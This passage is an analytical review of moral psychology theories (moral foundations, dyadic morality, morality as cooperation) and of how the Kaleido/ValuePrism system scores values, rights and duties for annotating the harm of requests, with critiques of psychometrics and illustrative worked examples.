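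Liberals and conservatives both valued care highly. In the American data, care accounts for about 12% of the variance in political orientation, compared with 34% for purity. This suggests a test of how annotators use a harm scale. If they think only about who gets hurt, the two groups should disagree relatively little. Larger political differences, especially over requests like the obscene song, would suggest that many annotators are expressing general disapproval.

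The MFQ-2 results help explain why researchers disagreed about whether fairness is a liberal concern. Atari and colleagues used all six foundations together to predict people's positions on a ten-point left-right scale in the 19 countries. Each additional point on equality was associated with a position 0.57 points further left, and each additional point on proportionality with a position 0.30 points further right. The old questionnaire's fairness score correlated with both foundations, so these opposite associations partly cancelled out.

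In this analysis, purity was associated with a position only 0.13 points further right, although it correlated strongly with conservatism in the earlier data. The two results are compatible because this analysis holds the other five foundations fixed, and people who score high on purity also tend to score high on authority and loyalty.

### Do the answers form five groups?

If there are five foundations, answers to the original questionnaire should form five factors. In 2011 Graham and colleagues found that a five-factor model fit the answers better than models with two factors or one. But Atari and colleagues acknowledge that when later studies repeated the comparison in several countries, the five-factor model's fit was always well below the conventional thresholds for acceptable fit.

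The short form failed more clearly when researchers gave it to students in 27 countries. They first tried the five-factor model in nine of the countries, and in each one the estimated correlation between at least two foundations was above 1, which is impossible. This usually means that a model has more factors than the data can support. The researchers then pooled the nine countries and let the items move between factors, while steering them towards the original arrangement. Only 10 of the 20 items loaded mainly on their intended foundation.

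According to Atari and colleagues, Harper and Rhodes (2021) also couldn't reproduce the five factors in the United Kingdom and suggested that compassion and traditionalism might be enough to describe the responses. In a comparison of Iran and the United States, even configural invariance failed, meaning that the items didn't load on the same factors in both countries. One study found the short form invariant between WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, but Atari and colleagues object that this split groups very different countries together.

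Reliability was also a problem, particularly for the foundations closest to harm. In a sample of Americans and Indians, the original questionnaire had an alpha of 0.66 for care and 0.64 for fairness, compared with 0.86 for purity. Random error could therefore make care look less closely related to harm ratings than it is.

The MFQ-2 is much more reliable. Atari and colleagues report omega, a reliability coefficient related to alpha. Its average across the 19 countries is at least 0.82 for every foundation and 0.90 for care.

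Its structure is also better, but the paper's claim that the six-factor model fits well is too strong. The RMSEA was 0.052, which is good. But the comparative fit index, which measures how much better a model fits than one that assumes no correlations, was 0.896, below the commonly recommended 0.95. The index rose to 0.979 in a more flexible analysis that let every item load on every factor, but four of the 36 items loaded more strongly on authority than on their own foundation. One of these, a purity item about treating the body as a temple, loaded 0.37 on authority and 0.21 on purity.

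Comparisons between countries are more reliable for five of the six foundations than for the sixth, purity. Atari and colleagues accept average scores as comparable when no more than 25% of the item intercepts differ between countries. The share was 5.3% for care and 24.6% for loyalty, just under the limit, but 39.5% for purity. Purity also has some of the largest differences between countries, with averages from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt.

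The averages raise another problem, which the discussion of Schwartz's questionnaires has already made familiar. People in Egypt scored high on almost everything and people in Japan scored low on almost everything:

| Country | Purity | Average of all six foundations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.19 | 4.18 | 0.01 |
| Japan | 2.63 | 2.73 | −0.10 |
| Ireland | 2.51 | 3.33 | −0.82 |

On the raw scores, Japan resembles Ireland and is far from Egypt. Relative to the other foundations, purity is about as important in Japan as in Egypt, and much less important in Ireland. It isn't obvious which comparison is right. Schwartz's theory is about priorities, which is a good reason to subtract a person's average from each of their scores. In moral foundations theory, a person can hold one foundation strongly without holding another less strongly, so Egyptians may really have stronger moral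 concerns of every kind. But all 36 statements are worded so that agreeing raises the score, and a habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern.

Many researchers also combine the foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity are the "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Atari and colleagues looked for a two-group division in each of the 19 countries and found one only in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru. In Peru, equality was grouped with purity, unlike in the division the theory's founders had in mind. A single "binding" score may therefore make sense for American annotators but mislead a researcher who recruits annotators elsewhere.

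### Is any of it innate?

A better questionnaire still wouldn't show that the foundations are innate, because adults in 19 countries have had decades of upbringing, schooling and television. Suhler and Churchland (2011) argued that claims of innateness need support from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology, or must at least agree with their findings. Otherwise, they thought, talk of innate moral modules was "hand waving".

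Haidt and Joseph replied in the same year with a more detailed account of what they meant by modules. In the 2013 chapter, they and their colleagues accept that developmental psychology is a crucial test, but refuse to name genes or brain circuits. They point out that nobody had found a set of genes that together explained even 5% of the differences in people's height. They argue that demanding the genes for loyalty, which depends far more on culture than height does, would rule out all claims of innateness in psychology.

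This is a fair answer to a demand for specific genes. It is less satisfying as a defence of the particular foundations, because the developmental evidence is uneven. Graham and colleagues set five criteria for a foundation:

- People apply it when judging others whose acts don't affect them.
- It produces automatic emotional reactions.
- It is widespread across cultures.
- There is evidence that people are innately prepared for it.
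- There is an evolutionary model that explains it.

The studies cited as evidence of innate preparedness cover both infants and other primates for care, fairness and loyalty, but only other primates for authority. No study of either kind is cited for purity. Purity therefore has the weakest evidence for innateness of the five foundations, and its scores are also the hardest to compare between countries.

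Twin studies do not settle whether the foundations are innate. Zakharin (2022) estimated that genetic differences account for 49% of the variation in the individualizing domain and 66% in the binding domain. But heritability concerns differences between people, while the theory is about a first draft that they all share. Having ten fingers is innate, yet its heritability is close to zero because most people who have fewer lost them in accidents. Genes could also affect how much people value purity through a general trait such as anxiety, without any innate mechanism for purity.

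### Foundations and Schwartz's values

Atari and colleagues also gave some of their participants questions from the Schwartz Value Survey. They grouped some of the survey's items by foundation rather than calculating all ten values. Each correlation in the table comes from only one of six subsamples, which averaged 235 people.

| Items from Schwartz's survey | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
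|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Equality and social justice | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Success | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Loyalty, national and family security | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Tradition, obedience, social order, respect, authority | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
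| Clean, devout, spiritual, self-discipline | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Authority correlates very highly (0.76) with the tradition items, but the items in the two questionnaires are almost the same. In one, people rate obedience as a value, and in the other, they say whether obedience to parents is an important virtue. The equality foundation correlates at only 0.29 with valuing social justice and equality, a weaker correlation than care has with those values. Most of the MFQ-2's equality statements are about everyone having the same money or resources, which many people who value social justice don't want.

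Only one of the 36 correlations is negative, and it is weak. Schwartz places benevolence and personal success on opposite sides of his circle, yet both correlate at more than 0.40 with authority. A tendency among respondents to give high ratings to everything would explain this, so the table probably overstates some of the links.

In a meta-analysis of five large cross-cultural samples, with 32,492 people in all, people who put self-transcendence ahead of self-enhancement tended to score higher on the individualizing foundations, and people who put conservation ahead of openness to change scored higher on the binding ones. Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Basic value orientations and moral foundations*, hypothesized the same two pairings and expected to find them in the genetic influences on values and foundations as well. Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When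 Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality* describes another meta-analysis, in which the strength of the links varied with the context in which people live.

The meta-analysis of five samples also tested whether values and foundations each explain something about moral variables that the other doesn't, and its author concluded that they are distinct constructs. How much a second questionnaire adds will still depend on which scores a researcher combines. Suppose that harm ratings of the parent's request correlate at −0.30 with annotators' authority scores and at −0.25 with how much they value tradition (both figures are invented). Authority alone explains 0.09 of the variance. With two predictors, the explained variance is

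$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the predictors' correlations with the ratings and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If authority and tradition correlate at 0.76, as in the table, adding tradition raises the explained variance from 0.090 to 0.091. If they correlated at only 0.12, as care and tradition do, it would rise to 0.136. An annotator's answers about tradition are therefore nearly worthless to a researcher who already has the authority score, but could still be useful to one who has measured only care.

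## Whether moral judgment rests on harm, on cooperation or on several foundations

According to moral foundations theory, an annotator can condemn the obscene song for a grandfather's grave without seeing a victim. The psychologist Kurt Gray thinks she almost certainly does see one. He and his colleagues argue that people condemn acts, including disloyal, disobedient and impure ones, to the extent that the acts look to them like someone hurting someone. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues instead that moral rules exist because they help people cooperate. A harm scale measures what all moral judgments have in common if Gray is right, but it may measure several things at once if he is wrong.

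### An agent, a victim and damage

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, proposed that people make moral judgments using a template of two minds, an agent who acts intentionally and a "patient" who suffers. They called the pair a moral dyad, and the theory became known as dyadic morality. Many commentators thought the claim went well beyond the evidence. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, concede this and offer a more careful version of the theory.

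In this version, people condemn an act when it breaks a norm, feels bad and seems harmful. A man who spits in his soup at a restaurant and then eats it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but hardly anyone thinks he deserves punishment. Schein and Gray say this is because the act doesn't seem harmful.

In this account, harm means that an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable patient. The agent, the patient and the causal link are all matters of perception and come in degrees. Almost everyone condemns a chief executive who hits a two-year-old in the face, but few people condemn a one-year-old who squashes an ant, because toddlers don't plan much and ants don't seem to feel much.

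People with different beliefs can therefore see different victims. Moral foundations theorists treat the Brahmin son who eats meat after his father's death as a case of impurity. But many Brahmins believe that the son's vegetarian diet cleanses his father's "death pollution", and that eating chicken condemns the father's soul to eternal suffering. To someone who believes this, the meal severely harms the father.

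Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes the theory as a formula:

$$\text{wrongness} \propto f(\text{agent's intentionality} \times \text{patient's vulnerability} \times \text{causality of the harm})$$

The multiplication is only a placeholder for more detailed equations, but it shows how the theory differs from a weighted sum. If any of the three factors is zero, the product is zero, which is why nobody thinks it wrong to smash a rock, no matter how hard someone hits it.

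For the parent's request to read a daughter's messages, suppose that Nadia puts intentionality at 0.9, vulnerability at 0.8 and causality at 1. The product is 0.72, which matches her rating of 72. Tom agrees about the first two but puts causality at 0.2, because he doubts that the reading will do much damage, and he gets 0.14. Irene gets 0.72 with different people in mind, a jealous man and his girlfriend. (These scores are illustrative and not the output of a real system.)

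According to Varshney, people who disagree morally do the same calculation with different perceptions. So if Nadia persuaded Tom that the reading would damage the girl as much as Nadia fears, he should move to 72 as well. A pluralist would expect some of the gap to remain if Tom also cares more than Nadia about parental authority.

The formula does not easily explain why people condemn acts that happen to hurt nobody, such as driving home drunk without an accident. Critics of the 2012 paper raised negligence and recklessness as counterexamples, and Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, suggested that such a simple template may not account for several findings about moral judgment. Schein and Gray answer that people imagine what could have happened, and that this potential harm counts. Their answer is reasonable, but it broadens the category of "perceived harm",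 which becomes broader still later in the argument.

The neatest evidence for the template comes from a study by Hester, Payne and Gray, in which people read sentences with made-up verbs, such as "John gished Mary", and judged them under time pressure. Participants condemned John more if the sentence included Mary, if he gished her intentionally rather than accidentally, and if she cried rather than laughed. Because the verbs had no meaning, participants can only have been reacting to the structure of the sentence. This shows that the template is enough to produce condemnation, but not that condemnation always requires it. Moral foundations theorists already accept that perceived suffering is enough.

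### How condemnation creates victims

In the theory, moral judgment also affects how people perceive harm. Once people judge an act immoral, they tend to fill in whatever the template lacks. If they see a wrongdoer but no victim, they perceive one, and if they see suffering but no culprit, they may blame a company, the government or God. Schein and Gray call this dyadic completion.

In one experiment, participants first encountered supposedly harmless offences, such as desecrating a Bible, and then looked at pictures of children. They saw more suffering in the children's faces than other participants did, but no more boredom, so the offences hadn't simply made everything look worse. In another study, researchers taught seven-year-olds that certain arbitrary acts were "just wrong", and the children came to associate those acts with harm.

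Judgments of harm and wrongness reinforce each other in a loop. An act that seems somewhat harmful comes to seem somewhat wrong, which makes it seem more harmful, and so on. People largely treated smoking as a matter of taste until they began to think about children breathing other people's smoke. *Moralization and Harmification* uses the same loop to explain why concepts such as bullying, trauma and prejudice have come to cover more and more cases.

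This is a plausible account of how moral disputes escalate, but it also makes the theory much harder to test. If perceived harm and condemnation are correlated, either could be causing the other.

### The dog, the flag and the siblings

The argument that people judge some harmless acts to be wrong began with a set of stories in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) presented the stories to 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Brazil and the United States. In one, a car kills a family's dog outside their house, and the family cooks and eats it because they have heard that dog meat is delicious. In another, someone cleans a toilet with a flag.

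Students at elite universities treated the acts as breaches of convention or matters of personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought the acts were morally wrong, and their emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than their views about harm did. Haidt later stressed that social class had made much more difference than nationality.

That result is a problem for dyadic morality, although feelings and perceived harm may be less separate than it suggests. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes gut arousal from appraisals such as rating an act as disgusting. Someone who calls an act disgusting has already evaluated it, and that evaluation could draw on perceived harm.

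In 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy asked people about a brother and sister who have sex once, secretly and lovingly, and assured participants that nobody was harmed. People condemned the siblings anyway but couldn't say why, a reaction the researchers called moral dumbfounding. The study was never published, but by 2016 other researchers had cited it more than 200 times, usually as evidence that people have moral intuitions unconnected to harm.

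Schein and Gray object that the researchers, not the participants, decided the act was harmless. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2015, they asked participants whether they believed that the siblings' sex would have no bad consequences. Participants did not believe it, and they didn't change their minds in interviews even when researchers argued the point. Schein and Gray compare dumbfounded participants to someone who has to explain a fear of flying without mentioning danger. That person would also be speechless, but nobody would conclude that the fear has nothing to do with danger.

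I think this seriously weakens dumbfounding as evidence for harmless wrongs. But a pluralist can reply using Gray's own theory. If condemning an act makes people see victims, then participants who already found incest revolting should reject the assurance that it was harmless, so both theories predict their disbelief.

Schein and Gray also return to the adults whom Haidt and colleagues asked about consensual incest in 1993. Of these, 45% thought it universally wrong, 64% thought it deserved punishment and 59% named a victim. Schein and Gray see a close alignment between harm and condemnation, but the percentages don't show whether the same people gave both answers. Since 41% named no victim, anywhere from 5% to 41% of the sample wanted to punish the act without naming a victim. The smaller that share, the more the result would favor Gray's view over Haidt's.

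### What people see when they have to hurry

If people invent victims afterwards to justify themselves, they should see fewer of them when they have no time to think. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested this in 2014. Participants rated the immorality of three kinds of act and whether each had victims:

- plainly harmful acts, such as murder
- plainly harmless acts, such as taking the bus
- supposedly harmless offences, such as rubbing faeces on a Bible

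Half the participants had plenty of time and were told to think carefully, while the other half had to answer quickly and intuitively. The hurried participants saw more harm, so judging an offence harmless seems to take effort.

In a related experiment, people took about 600 milliseconds to class murder and rape as harmful, about 800 for lying and prostitution, and about 850 for gossip. Their judgments of immorality followed the same pattern.

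These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that claims of harm are mostly justifications people deliberately construct after making a moral judgment. They are weaker evidence against a separate purity intuition. Suppose that seeing a soiled Bible triggers disgust, disgust leads to condemnation, and condemnation automatically makes people perceive a victim, all within a second. Hurried participants would then report a victim, while those with more time might decide there wasn't one. The experiment therefore shows that people perceive harm early, but not whether they do so before feeling disgust and condemning the act.

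### Whether impurity is just odd and mild

Researchers usually compare harm with purity by asking people to judge stories. The harm stories involve acts such as sticking a pin into a child's hand, and the purity stories involve acts such as rolling in urine, selling one's soul or having sex with a frozen chicken. Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued in 2015 that such purity stories are also stranger and less serious than the harm stories, so people may judge the two sets differently for reasons unrelated to purity. Schein and Gray argue that these stories are too unrepresentative to support a general theory of moral psychology.

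They argue that severity explains the finding that intent matters less for incest than for violence. People rate murder as worse than incest, and since intent is part of what makes an act harmful, they expect it to matter more for the more harmful act. In their view, the finding therefore doesn't require a separate system for purity. The argument would be more convincing if they compared a grave purity violation with an equally grave injury.

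Gray and Keeney also found that perceived harm predicted how strongly people condemned purity violations, with a correlation of 0.70. In a study of genetically modified food, which other researchers had linked to purity, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variance in condemnation as disgust did. Schein and Gray acknowledge that these are correlations between self-reports.

In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a blog post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schein and Gray repeat the claim that such studies disconfirm moral foundations theory "on its own terms". Defenders of the theory, also writing for the society, accuse them of a bait-and-switch, in which they use evidence for a weak hypothesis (that perceived harm goes along with most moral judgments) to claim a strong one (that all morality comes down to harm). A correlation of 0.70 leaves about half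 of the variance unexplained, so on its own it supports only the weak hypothesis.

Schein and Gray have softened the strong hypothesis since 2012. They now describe a statistical relationship that allows rare exceptions, and they say that emotions and norms can amplify condemnation once people see an act as a moral issue. But Gray still defends the general claim. According to Deseret News (2025), his book *Outraged* puts the perception of harm at the core of all moral judgments.

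I think the theory's main weakness is how it treats values that people see as good in themselves. Schein and Gray suggest that people may see purity or freedom as something vulnerable that an act can damage, and that this damage leads to concrete suffering later. They cite an Indian participant who said that a widow who eats "hot" foods will lose her sanctity and suffer for it. They admit that they haven't tested this idea. If damage to purity itself counts as harm, every purity violation is harmful by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

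Rights cause a similar difficulty. Schein and Gray think that disputes about abortion are about whether the fetus can suffer. In a letter in The Psychologist's *Morals and harm* (2016), a reader calls this untrue and says that people on both sides are arguing about principles and rights. A simpler case is the man who sits in his neighbour's armchair while she is out. Many people would say that he wronged her. To fit this judgment into the template, Gray has to say that they imagine some harm to her, such as the fright she would have had if she had come home early. Perhaps they do, but someone could also think he wronged her simply because it's her house.

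Pluralism also has weaknesses. Pluralists have to explain why people so quickly see victims in acts that researchers chose for being victimless, and why even people who say they would oppose genetically modified food whatever its benefits tie their opposition more to harm than to disgust. Schein and Gray add that "purity" can be an empty explanation. If a psychologist defines purity as moral concern about sex and religion, then saying that people disagree about sex education because they differ in purity only restates the disagreement.

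In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured how language models' internal activity differed between short stories labelled by foundation. Across 14 models, the foundations corresponded to clearly separable directions in that activity, which Yu and colleagues take as support for pluralism over a single dimension of harm. I doubt this result tells us much about the dispute, because stories about incest and treason differ in subject matter, so a model's activity should differ between them on either theory. Schein and Gray accept that the foundations are useful categories, like genres of music, but deny that each has its own mechanism.

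### Morality as cooperation

Curry instead asks what moral rules are for. His answer, morality as cooperation, comes from evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of which strategies do well when the outcome depends on what others do.

Suppose two people want the same mango, which is worth 4 to either of them. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury worth −10, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2, or −3. If they both follow the rule that whoever picked the mango keeps it, the picker gets 4 and the other gets 0. If each is equally likely to pick first, each can expect 2. Both are better off with the rule than with a fight, even the one who goes without the mango. According to Curry, respect for property solves this sort of problem, and other moral rules solve other problems of cooperation.

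He identifies seven kinds. The table lists them beside the closest moral foundations. The pairings partly follow *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026), which uses both theories to detect moral language.

| Kind of cooperation | What people count as good | Closest moral foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Helping relatives | None exactly; care overlaps with it |
| Group | Standing by one's side | Loyalty |
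| Reciprocity | Returning favours, keeping bargains | Fairness |
| Heroism | Taking risks for others | None |
| Deference | Respecting superiors | Authority |
| Fairness | Dividing disputed goods equitably | Fairness, especially equality |
| Property | Leaving other people's things alone | None |

Curry's list has no separate entry for purity or for care for strangers, but it includes ownership, which Haidt and his colleagues left off theirs. Curry also has the simplest explanation of the armchair case. The man entered someone else's house, and a rule against doing so is useful to everybody, whether or not this visit hurt anyone.

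In 2019 Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory on ethnographic records from 60 societies. They searched the records for passages about each of the seven kinds of behaviour and noted whether the people being described thought it good or bad. Of 962 judgments, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could be admirable because it showed that a man wasn't afraid of them. Most of the seven kinds of behaviour appeared in most societies and in every part of the world.

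This is impressive evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation, but weaker evidence that morality consists of cooperation, because the researchers searched only for cooperative behaviour. They would not have counted a passage in which villagers condemned someone for eating a forbidden animal, the kind of case Haidt would bring up.

Curry and other colleagues also wrote a questionnaire for the seven domains, using the same two kinds of question as the original moral foundations questionnaire. They reported that the answers supported seven separate domains. This result fits the theory, but as with Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, people can answer questions about property and bravery differently without having an evolved mechanism for each.

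Fu and Rizoiu's system predicts which moral foundations a text expresses, using scores for Curry's seven domains as one of its inputs. When they removed those scores, the system became less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. On a set of debate arguments, for example, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.54 to 0.43. The foundations and Curry's domains therefore seem to capture somewhat different information about a text, though this doesn't show which of them describes the mind better.

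In the parent's request, family and deference would support the parent, while property might support the daughter because the phone is hers. (These labels are again illustrative, not a system's output.) Irene's worry about a stranger's girlfriend fits none of the seven very well, although it is the easiest of the three to state in terms of harm.

### What a harm scale measures

If dyadic morality is right, a scale from harmless to harmful is close to a pure measure of what drives moral judgment. Values, rights and foundations would affect the ratings by changing who people see as vulnerable and how much damage they expect. If a researcher already knows how much harm an annotator perceives in an act, a label such as "purity" or "authority" should barely improve a prediction of how wrong the annotator thinks the act is.

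If the foundations are distinct, a single scale mixes several concerns, and two annotators who agree completely about who gets hurt could still rate the obscene song very differently. If Curry's theory is right, the useful labels would be those for cooperation. A label for property or bravery should help predict condemnation, and a label for purity should help only when the impure act also lets somebody down.

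A high correlation between harm and wrongness fits both Gray's view and Haidt's, so it can't be used to choose between them. Impurity could make people see harm, which then makes them condemn. It could also make them condemn directly, and the condemnation then makes them see harm. The invented figures below set the correlation at 0.70 in both cases.

| | Impurity → harm → condemnation | Impurity → condemnation → harm |
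|---|---|---|
| Impurity and perceived harm | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Impurity and wrongness | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Perceived harm and wrongness | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| *R*² for wrongness, from harm alone | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| *R*² for wrongness, from harm and impurity | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The two accounts differ in how much the impurity label adds to the explained variance once harm is known. It adds nothing in the left-hand column and 0.11 in the right-hand column. A very small gain would be hard to interpret because harm ratings contain random error. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8, the label would add about 0.01 even in the left-hand column.

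To make this comparison, researchers have to ask annotators about harm and wrongness separately. It would also help to ask who would be hurt, how badly and how likely the harm is, and to let annotators name any victim, including a soul or a dead grandfather. Otherwise, a gain from the purity label might only mean that the researchers had left out the victim the annotator had in mind.

A better test would be an experiment using pairs of acts that people find equally odd and expect to do equally little damage, where one act in each pair is degrading and the other is not. Researchers could then look at the participants who accept that nobody gets hurt in either. If those participants still condemn the degrading act more, even when they have to answer in a hurry, perceived harm can't be the whole basis of moral judgment. If the difference disappears, purity would look much more like one of the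 ways people come to see harm.

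## Turning a text into values, rights, duties and harmful effects

To test any of these theories on thousands of requests, researchers need numbers that describe each request, such as how much of the daughter's privacy is at stake. Two systems use language models both to choose which considerations to score and to score each request on them. Kaleido lists the values, rights and duties that bear on an act, while SafetyAnalyst lists who might suffer or benefit if an AI assistant did what a user asked. The systems date from 2023 and 2024 and use models that are now several generations old, so their accuracy scores are mostly of historical interest, but later researchers have borrowed the way they break down a text.

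### A list of reasons for any act

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, define the three kinds of consideration that Kaleido lists:

- Values are intrinsic goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish, such as happiness or freedom.
- Rights are entitlements or claims that individuals have against others or society, usually on moral or legal grounds.
- Duties are moral obligations that people owe to others or to society at large, and they are reasons to act whether or not we want to.

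The definition of values conflates the philosophical sense (what is worth pursuing) with Schwartz's sense (what people do pursue). This hardly matters for a system meant to collect any consideration people might raise. The definition of rights covers what Hohfeld called claims, but not powers, such as the daughter's power to give permission.

The researchers started with 1.3 million queries typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of acts. They used a language model to remove queries that didn't describe an act or had nothing to do with morality, and reduced the large share of toxic and sexual material. This left 31,000 situations. They are an unusual sample of moral situations, presumably because many people were trying to trick Delphi. The largest cluster contains 732 situations about stealing bread to relieve hunger, and there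 are 77 about killing or saving mosquitoes.

GPT-4 then wrote roughly seven values, rights and duties for each situation, or 218,000 in all, at a cost of $1,043.80. It added a short explanation to each and a valence, which indicates whether the consideration supports the act, opposes it or could do either. Sorensen and colleagues named the resulting dataset ValuePrism. They had found that they could write more accurate lists themselves, but GPT-4's were often broader.

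GPT-4 also classified each duty as perfect (owed to someone in particular) or imperfect (owed to nobody in particular, like the duty to give to charity). Its answers were inconsistent. It labeled the duty to obey the law imperfect for a man who robs to eat, but perfect for a man who speeds to get his wife to hospital. The final dataset leaves out this distinction.

Finally, the researchers trained Kaleido, a much smaller model, to imitate GPT-4's lists. Kaleido learned four tasks, which the paper illustrates with the example of lying to protect a friend's feelings.

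| Task | Consideration given to the model | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | None | Honesty; the friend's well-being |
| Relevance | Honesty | Yes |
| Relevance | Economic well-being | No |
| Valence | Honesty | Opposes |
| Valence | The friend's well-being | Supports |
| Explanation | Honesty | Telling the truth may be better, even if it hurts |

During training, considerations counted as relevant to a situation if GPT-4 had written them for it, and as irrelevant if they came from other situations. The relevance score therefore estimates how likely GPT-4 was to mention a consideration.

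Kaleido generates 100 candidates for each new situation. The system sorts them by relevance, discards those below a cut-off and removes any that are too similar to one it has already kept. About eight remain, each with a relevance score and a valence.

The system looks for repeats only within each type, comparing values with values and rights with rights. For stealing candy from a baby, the published output includes respect for others' property as a value, the baby's right to have its property respected, and the duty to respect others' property. A reader will see that these are much the same, but a formula that adds them up will count respect for the baby's property three times.

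### How good the lists are

Three crowdworkers checked the entries for a tenth of the situations in ValuePrism. All three judged the entry good in 91% of cases and the valence correct in 87%. They could also add anything missing, but did so only 0.35% of the time. The standard was lenient, because they could approve an entry they disagreed with as long as someone else might reasonably think it.

The check shows that annotators rarely object to an entry, but it doesn't reliably identify the bad ones. Individual annotators approved 97% of entries. If each had rejected 3% at random, all three would have approved 0.97³, or 91%, which matches the reported figure. Kappa was only 0.04, so the annotators agreed little more than they would have by chance.

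Kaleido's output contains some plain mistakes. For "Gambling with my boss", it lists loyalty with the explanation that gambling may show loyalty, but gives the valence as "opposes".

Sorensen and colleagues also asked people to compare Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 new situations. The largest version of Kaleido won 58% of the comparisons overall, which is surprising for a model trained to copy GPT-4. The length of the lists may explain part of this. The table shows how a medium-sized version did when set to produce shorter or longer lists. GPT-4's lists averaged 7 entries, and 50% would be a tie.

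| Kaleido's setting | Entries per list | Wins overall | Wins on coverage | Wins on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lists | 5.0 | 39% | 27% | 32% |
| Standard | 8.2 | 56% | 65% | 59% |
| Long lists | 11.1 | 58% | 86% | 69% |

Longer lists should cover more, but there is no obvious reason for them to be more accurate, since the extra entries have lower relevance scores. Annotators probably gave some credit for length alone. The relevance filter still helps somewhat, since unfiltered lists of about the same length as the long ones won only 52% overall.

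The weakest result concerns the relevance score. The researchers asked 18 people about each of 700 entries and compared the share who found an entry relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlations were between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on the size of the model, so the score explained less than a tenth of the variance. People called nearly all the entries relevant, and such low variance tends to lower a correlation. Still, if a researcher uses "right to privacy, 0.9" as a text feature, the 0.9 is only a rough guide to how many people would find that right relevant.

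### Whose values the lists contain

GPT-4 might have written lists that suit some groups better than others. To test this, Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people in the United States, trying to include marginalized groups. The participants saw 683 entries for 100 situations and said whether they agreed with each entry and whether a perspective was missing. On average they agreed with 81% of the entries. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant differences between groups by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity or education.

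This doesn't show that ValuePrism represents all these groups. Some groups, such as the three Hindus and two Muslims, were far too small for a real difference to show up. Even for the 34 Hispanic participants, the agreement rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of 10 points. Bisexual participants reported a missing perspective 57% of the time, compared with 29% for straight participants. With so many comparisons, a gap like this could be due to chance, but it could also be real even though it wasn't statistically significant.

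Averages can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. Liberals agreed with 83% of the entries overall and conservatives with 80%, but the two groups disagreed about particular entries. All 19 liberals agreed that selling weapons to Saudi Arabia put the right to life at stake, compared with only 9 of 14 conservatives. For giving people things for free, 8 of 9 conservatives agreed that personal responsibility counted against it, compared with only 4 of 16 liberals. The researchers picked these cases because they were extreme.

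The larger problem is that everyone was reacting to a list that GPT-4 had already written. People are much better at judging the entries on a list than at noticing what is missing. Participants in this study did report a missing perspective 30% of the time, compared with 0.35% in the first check, but many of them wrote only "Yes" without naming it. Some of the other answers, such as "do what is correct", didn't fit the scheme of values, rights and duties. All the participants lived in the United States, so the study didn't test what readers in Lagos or Jakarta would find missing.

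Sorensen and colleagues separately checked ValuePrism against the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They extracted 41 rights from the declaration, used a language model to find the 20 closest entries in ValuePrism for each one, and looked through them for a match. They found one for 97.5% of the rights. The right without a match protects people's privacy, family, home and correspondence, and is the right the daughter would appeal to. ValuePrism does contain a "right to privacy", for example in its entry on declaring one's income to the tax office, so the search may have missed a match that was in the dataset.

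### From a list to a verdict

Kaleido's main purpose is to show the considerations, but the same scores can also produce a verdict on an act *a*:

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a)$$

*R* is the relevance of consideration *v* to the act, and *V*(*v* | *a*) is its valence, which Kaleido outputs as probabilities of "supports", "opposes" and "either". The table applies the formula to the parent's request, using invented numbers rather than Kaleido's output.

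| Consideration | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value: the child's safety | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Value: trust | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Right to privacy | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Duty to protect one's child | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | 3.6 | 1.53 | 1.62 | 0.45 |
| Share | | 42.5% | 45% | 12.5% |

The verdict is very slightly against the parent. If the list also included privacy as a value and as a duty, with the same scores, the share for "opposes" would rise from 45% to 61%.

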